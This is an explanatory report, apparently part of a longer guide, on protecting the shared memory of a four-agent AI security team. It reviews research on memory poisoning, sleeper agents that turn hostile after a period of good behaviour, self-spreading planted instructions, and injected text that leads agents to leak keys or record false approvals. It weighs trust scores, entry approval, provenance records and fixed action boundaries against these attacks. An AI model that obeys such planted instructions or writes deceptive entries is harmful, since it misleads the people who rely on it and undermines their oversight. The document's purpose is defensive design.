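A corrected entry does not show that the other agents have seen the correction. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 398 pairs of runs in which one run met a requirement and the other broke it. In one pair, both agents repaired a server's encryption settings, but a later rollback undid one of the repairs. The researchers then deleted one kind of evidence from the records, such as whether an agent had received a message or whether a repair had lasted. In 328 pairs (82.4%), the two records became identical, so an investigator could not have used them to tell which run broke the requirement.

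The percentage is high partly because Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the kind of evidence that distinguished the runs, so it doesn't measure how often real logs lack that evidence. The result still shows what to log. For laptop 212, an auditor would need to know which version the network agent had read, when the agent read it, and whether the isolation was still in force an hour later.

The team needs the same reading log to send out corrections. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) notes that in one system with access controls, filtering future searches doesn't remove what an agent already has in its context window. To correct an entry, the store would have to notify every agent that had read the old version.

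### Trust scores, approval and fixed boundaries

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory store that stays on the user's own computer and has a trust score for each agent that writes to it. Although the store is local to the computer, several agents can use it, so it is shared memory for the purposes of poisoning. Bhardwaj presents it as a defence against memory and context poisoning, which the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, includes in its list of ten critical threats to agentic applications.

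In the version Bhardwaj tested, the score is α/(α + β), where α is accumulated good evidence and β is accumulated bad evidence. An agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.67. If its score falls below 0.3, it can no longer write or delete. In simulations with ten agents and 200 operations each, a hostile agent ended at 0.048 and honest ones at about 0.946. A "sleeper," which behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory entries for 100, ended at 0.249.

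The sleeper's score was thus only just below the threshold after 100 hostile operations. If each operation added equally to β, the score fell below 0.3 after about 77 of them. An attacker who needs only one false entry would have succeeded long before then. The paper gives a different formula for the score elsewhere, under which agents start at 1.0, so it is unclear how closely the simulation matches the software.

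The signals that lower a score are poorly suited to a security team. They include sudden bursts of writing, which honest agents produce during an attack, and entries that contradict earlier ones. An agent that corrects a planted claim contradicts it, and the published list of signals does not distinguish corrections from lies. Search also slows as entries accumulate. It took 10.6 milliseconds with 100 entries but 1.17 seconds with 5,000, which four agents writing 50 entries a day each would reach in 25 days. Bhardwaj offers a faster index but did not test it.

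Zha and Wang, whose self-spreading instructions moved between agents through files and messages, propose to approve entries instead of scoring writers. Agents put their notes in a candidate store, which the software never loads automatically. A program moves a note to trusted memory only if it passes five checks:

- It fits a fixed format.
- It comes from a permitted source.
- It applies only where it is allowed to apply.
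- It claims no more authority than the limit.
- It expires soon enough.

The model can propose a note but can't approve one. Commands, permissions and free-form instructions for the future fail the first check.

A companion rule covers text that agents can't avoid reading, such as emails. After reading it, an agent can still summarise and analyse, but the software blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. Together, the defences stopped every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated on one of their three frameworks. Zha and Wang don't report how many trials they ran or how much delay the defences cause. The security team's work would slow down considerably, because its agents read attackers' text all day and nearly every firewall change would need approval.

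Bhattarai and Vu propose splitting the work to reduce this problem. One component reads untrusted material and proposes actions, and another carries them out without seeing the raw text. An ordinary program between them allows or denies each proposed action. The program also labels information as untrusted, internal or confidential, denies writes to memory shared between users by default, and logs every denial. If a hidden instruction in a document leads the model to propose emailing a secret key, the program blocks the email because of the key's label. This is a position paper, so its figures, such as a decision within 50 milliseconds and fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, are targets rather than results.

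| Design | Harm it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules and origin records (Margalit and colleagues) | Leaks between teams, outdated entries, claims nobody can trace | Slower writing, and corrections can be lost as duplicates | The developers' test of a live service, with no attacker |
| Check before committing (Khan) | Decisions based on entries that have since changed | Repeated work | Computer-checked proofs and sessions with several models |
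| Trust scores (Bhardwaj) | An agent that writes many false entries | Honest corrections may lower an agent's score | The developer's simulation |
| Approval of entries (Zha and Wang) | Planted instructions that return as trusted memory | Fixed formats and more waiting for approval | Success against known attacks on one framework |
| Fixed boundaries (Bhattarai and Vu) | Forbidden actions and disclosures | Staff must write the policies, and some legitimate work stops | An argument and a worked design |

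### When a permitted writer has been deceived

An access rule can establish that the account agent wrote an entry and had permission to do so, but not that the entry is true. When the account agent copies a false approval from the username box of a failed login, it breaks no rule. Zha and Wang point out that permissions in general treat a legitimate write and one that an attacker has induced as the same operation. A trust score doesn't help either, because the account agent has an excellent record.

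The best reply is to restrict which sources can support which claims. If the record of origin is accurate, it traces the approval to text that an outsider typed into a login page. A program can then reject the approval without judging its plausibility, using a rule that accepts approvals of security tests only from the calendar that staff maintain. This works for claims with an official source, but not for ordinary observations such as "this employee often logs in from Lisbon." An intruder with a stolen password could make that observation true by logging in from Lisbon for a week.

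For those, the team can ask for confirmation from a second source that is independent of the first. A second agent may not meet that requirement. If the network agent confirms the claim after reading it in the shared store, the team still has only one source. Bhattarai and Vu describe a related dilemma. If agent A trusts B and B trusts C, then letting A trust C gives an attacker a path through the weakest of them, but forbidding it prevents the agents from building on each other's work. Recording the original source of a claim, and not just the last agent to repeat it, at least lets A decide case by case.

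Another approach is to accept that some beliefs will be false and control the actions that follow. Fixed boundaries work well for actions such as opening a firewall or sending out a file. They do much less against the false approval, because it makes an agent ignore an attack, which leaves a program that vets actions with no action to block. The company would have to treat closing an alert as an action that needs a reason, and have staff review a sample of closed alerts.

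Records of origin can also narrow the clean-up once the deception is discovered, but how much they help depends on what counts as a link between entries. If an agent lists only the entries it says it used, it may leave some out. If the software lists everything in the agent's context window, almost every new entry soon becomes suspect. Suppose a store holds 2,000 entries, the team adds 200 a day, and each agent reads 20 entries at random before it writes. By a rough calculation, well over half of the entries from the next ten days would trace back to a single false one. Real agents read more selectively, but the example shows how a complete record of origin can still leave a long list of suspect entries.

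The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory and privileges between agents may be a longer-lasting defence than filtering prompts. The objection therefore holds against access rules used alone, and is a reason to put less in the shared store.

### Where the four-agent team keeps its information

The following plan for the security team combines NIST's advice on provenance and restricted access with the designs that have the best evidence or the simplest mechanism. An indicator of attack is a detail, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that reveals a known attacker.

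| Information | Where it is | Who can write it | If the shared store is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Log servers, where each monitoring agent reads its own kind | Logging software | Nothing changes |
| Confirmed indicators of attack | Shared store, open to all four agents | An approval program, after a second source or a person confirms | Agents use dated local copies |
| Passwords and keys | A separate vault, outside every agent's memory | Staff | Nothing changes |
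| Standing rules | A signed file that the software adds to each agent's instructions | Staff | Agents keep the last signed copy |
| Current hypotheses | A separate part of the shared store, marked unconfirmed | All four agents | Agents keep their own and message the orchestrator |
| Record of actions | A log that allows additions but no changes | The programs that carry out the actions | Staff use a second copy on another system |

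Raw logs stay out of shared memory because they are large and full of text that attackers control. Agents can't write to the logs, so a compromised agent can't erase evidence. The monitoring agents instead add short records of unusual events, with identifiers, to the unconfirmed part of the shared store.

Confirmed indicators belong in the shared store because every agent can use them at once. They need approval because a false one could make the team block an innocent supplier. They also need an expiry date, since an attacker's address may later belong to someone else. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) warns that a memory that only grows fills with stale and contradictory advice. It also recommends that entries start private, which is a sensible default for anything the table doesn't cover.

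An agent can use a password without seeing it. The agent requests an action, and a program takes the password from a vault and logs in. An attacker who takes over the agent can still request harmful actions, but can't steal the password and use it elsewhere. The vault is a single point of failure, so staff need an emergency way to log in without it.

Standing rules are in a file that agents can't change, which protects the rules from compaction and planted instructions. However, adding a rule to this file is slow, and staff may need a new one within minutes during an incident. The company should therefore prepare a quick way to sign temporary rules.

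Hypotheses are the hardest to place. Agents must share them to combine their evidence, but one agent's early guess can sway the rest. Each agent should therefore record its own interpretation of the evidence before it reads the others'. Entries should also list their sources and expire unless someone confirms them. Ding and colleagues offer a useful principle for stored state, which is that information should not reach a wider audience as it moves through the system. For example, a summary of a confidential investigation should be at least as restricted as the investigation itself.

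The programs that carry out actions also log them, because an agent's own account may be mistaken or dishonest. The log also holds the version of each shared-memory entry that an agent relied on, so an auditor could discover what went wrong with laptop 212.

If the shared store fails, the team loses its shared view of the network but can still monitor it. The monitoring agents send the orchestrator the same short event records as direct messages. They can keep isolating employees' laptops, but reconnecting a machine or opening a firewall port requires a member of staff, because the agents can no longer check for recent changes. Disconnecting the payment server still requires a manager's approval. An attacker might disable the store, so its loss must never give an agent extra permissions.

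A corrupted store is more dangerous than a missing one because the agents keep relying on it. Staff who suspect corruption should take the store offline and follow the same plan as for a missing store. When it returns, notes the agents made in the meantime go into its unconfirmed part and need approval like any others, because an attacker may have been sending messages to the agents while nobody could compare their accounts.
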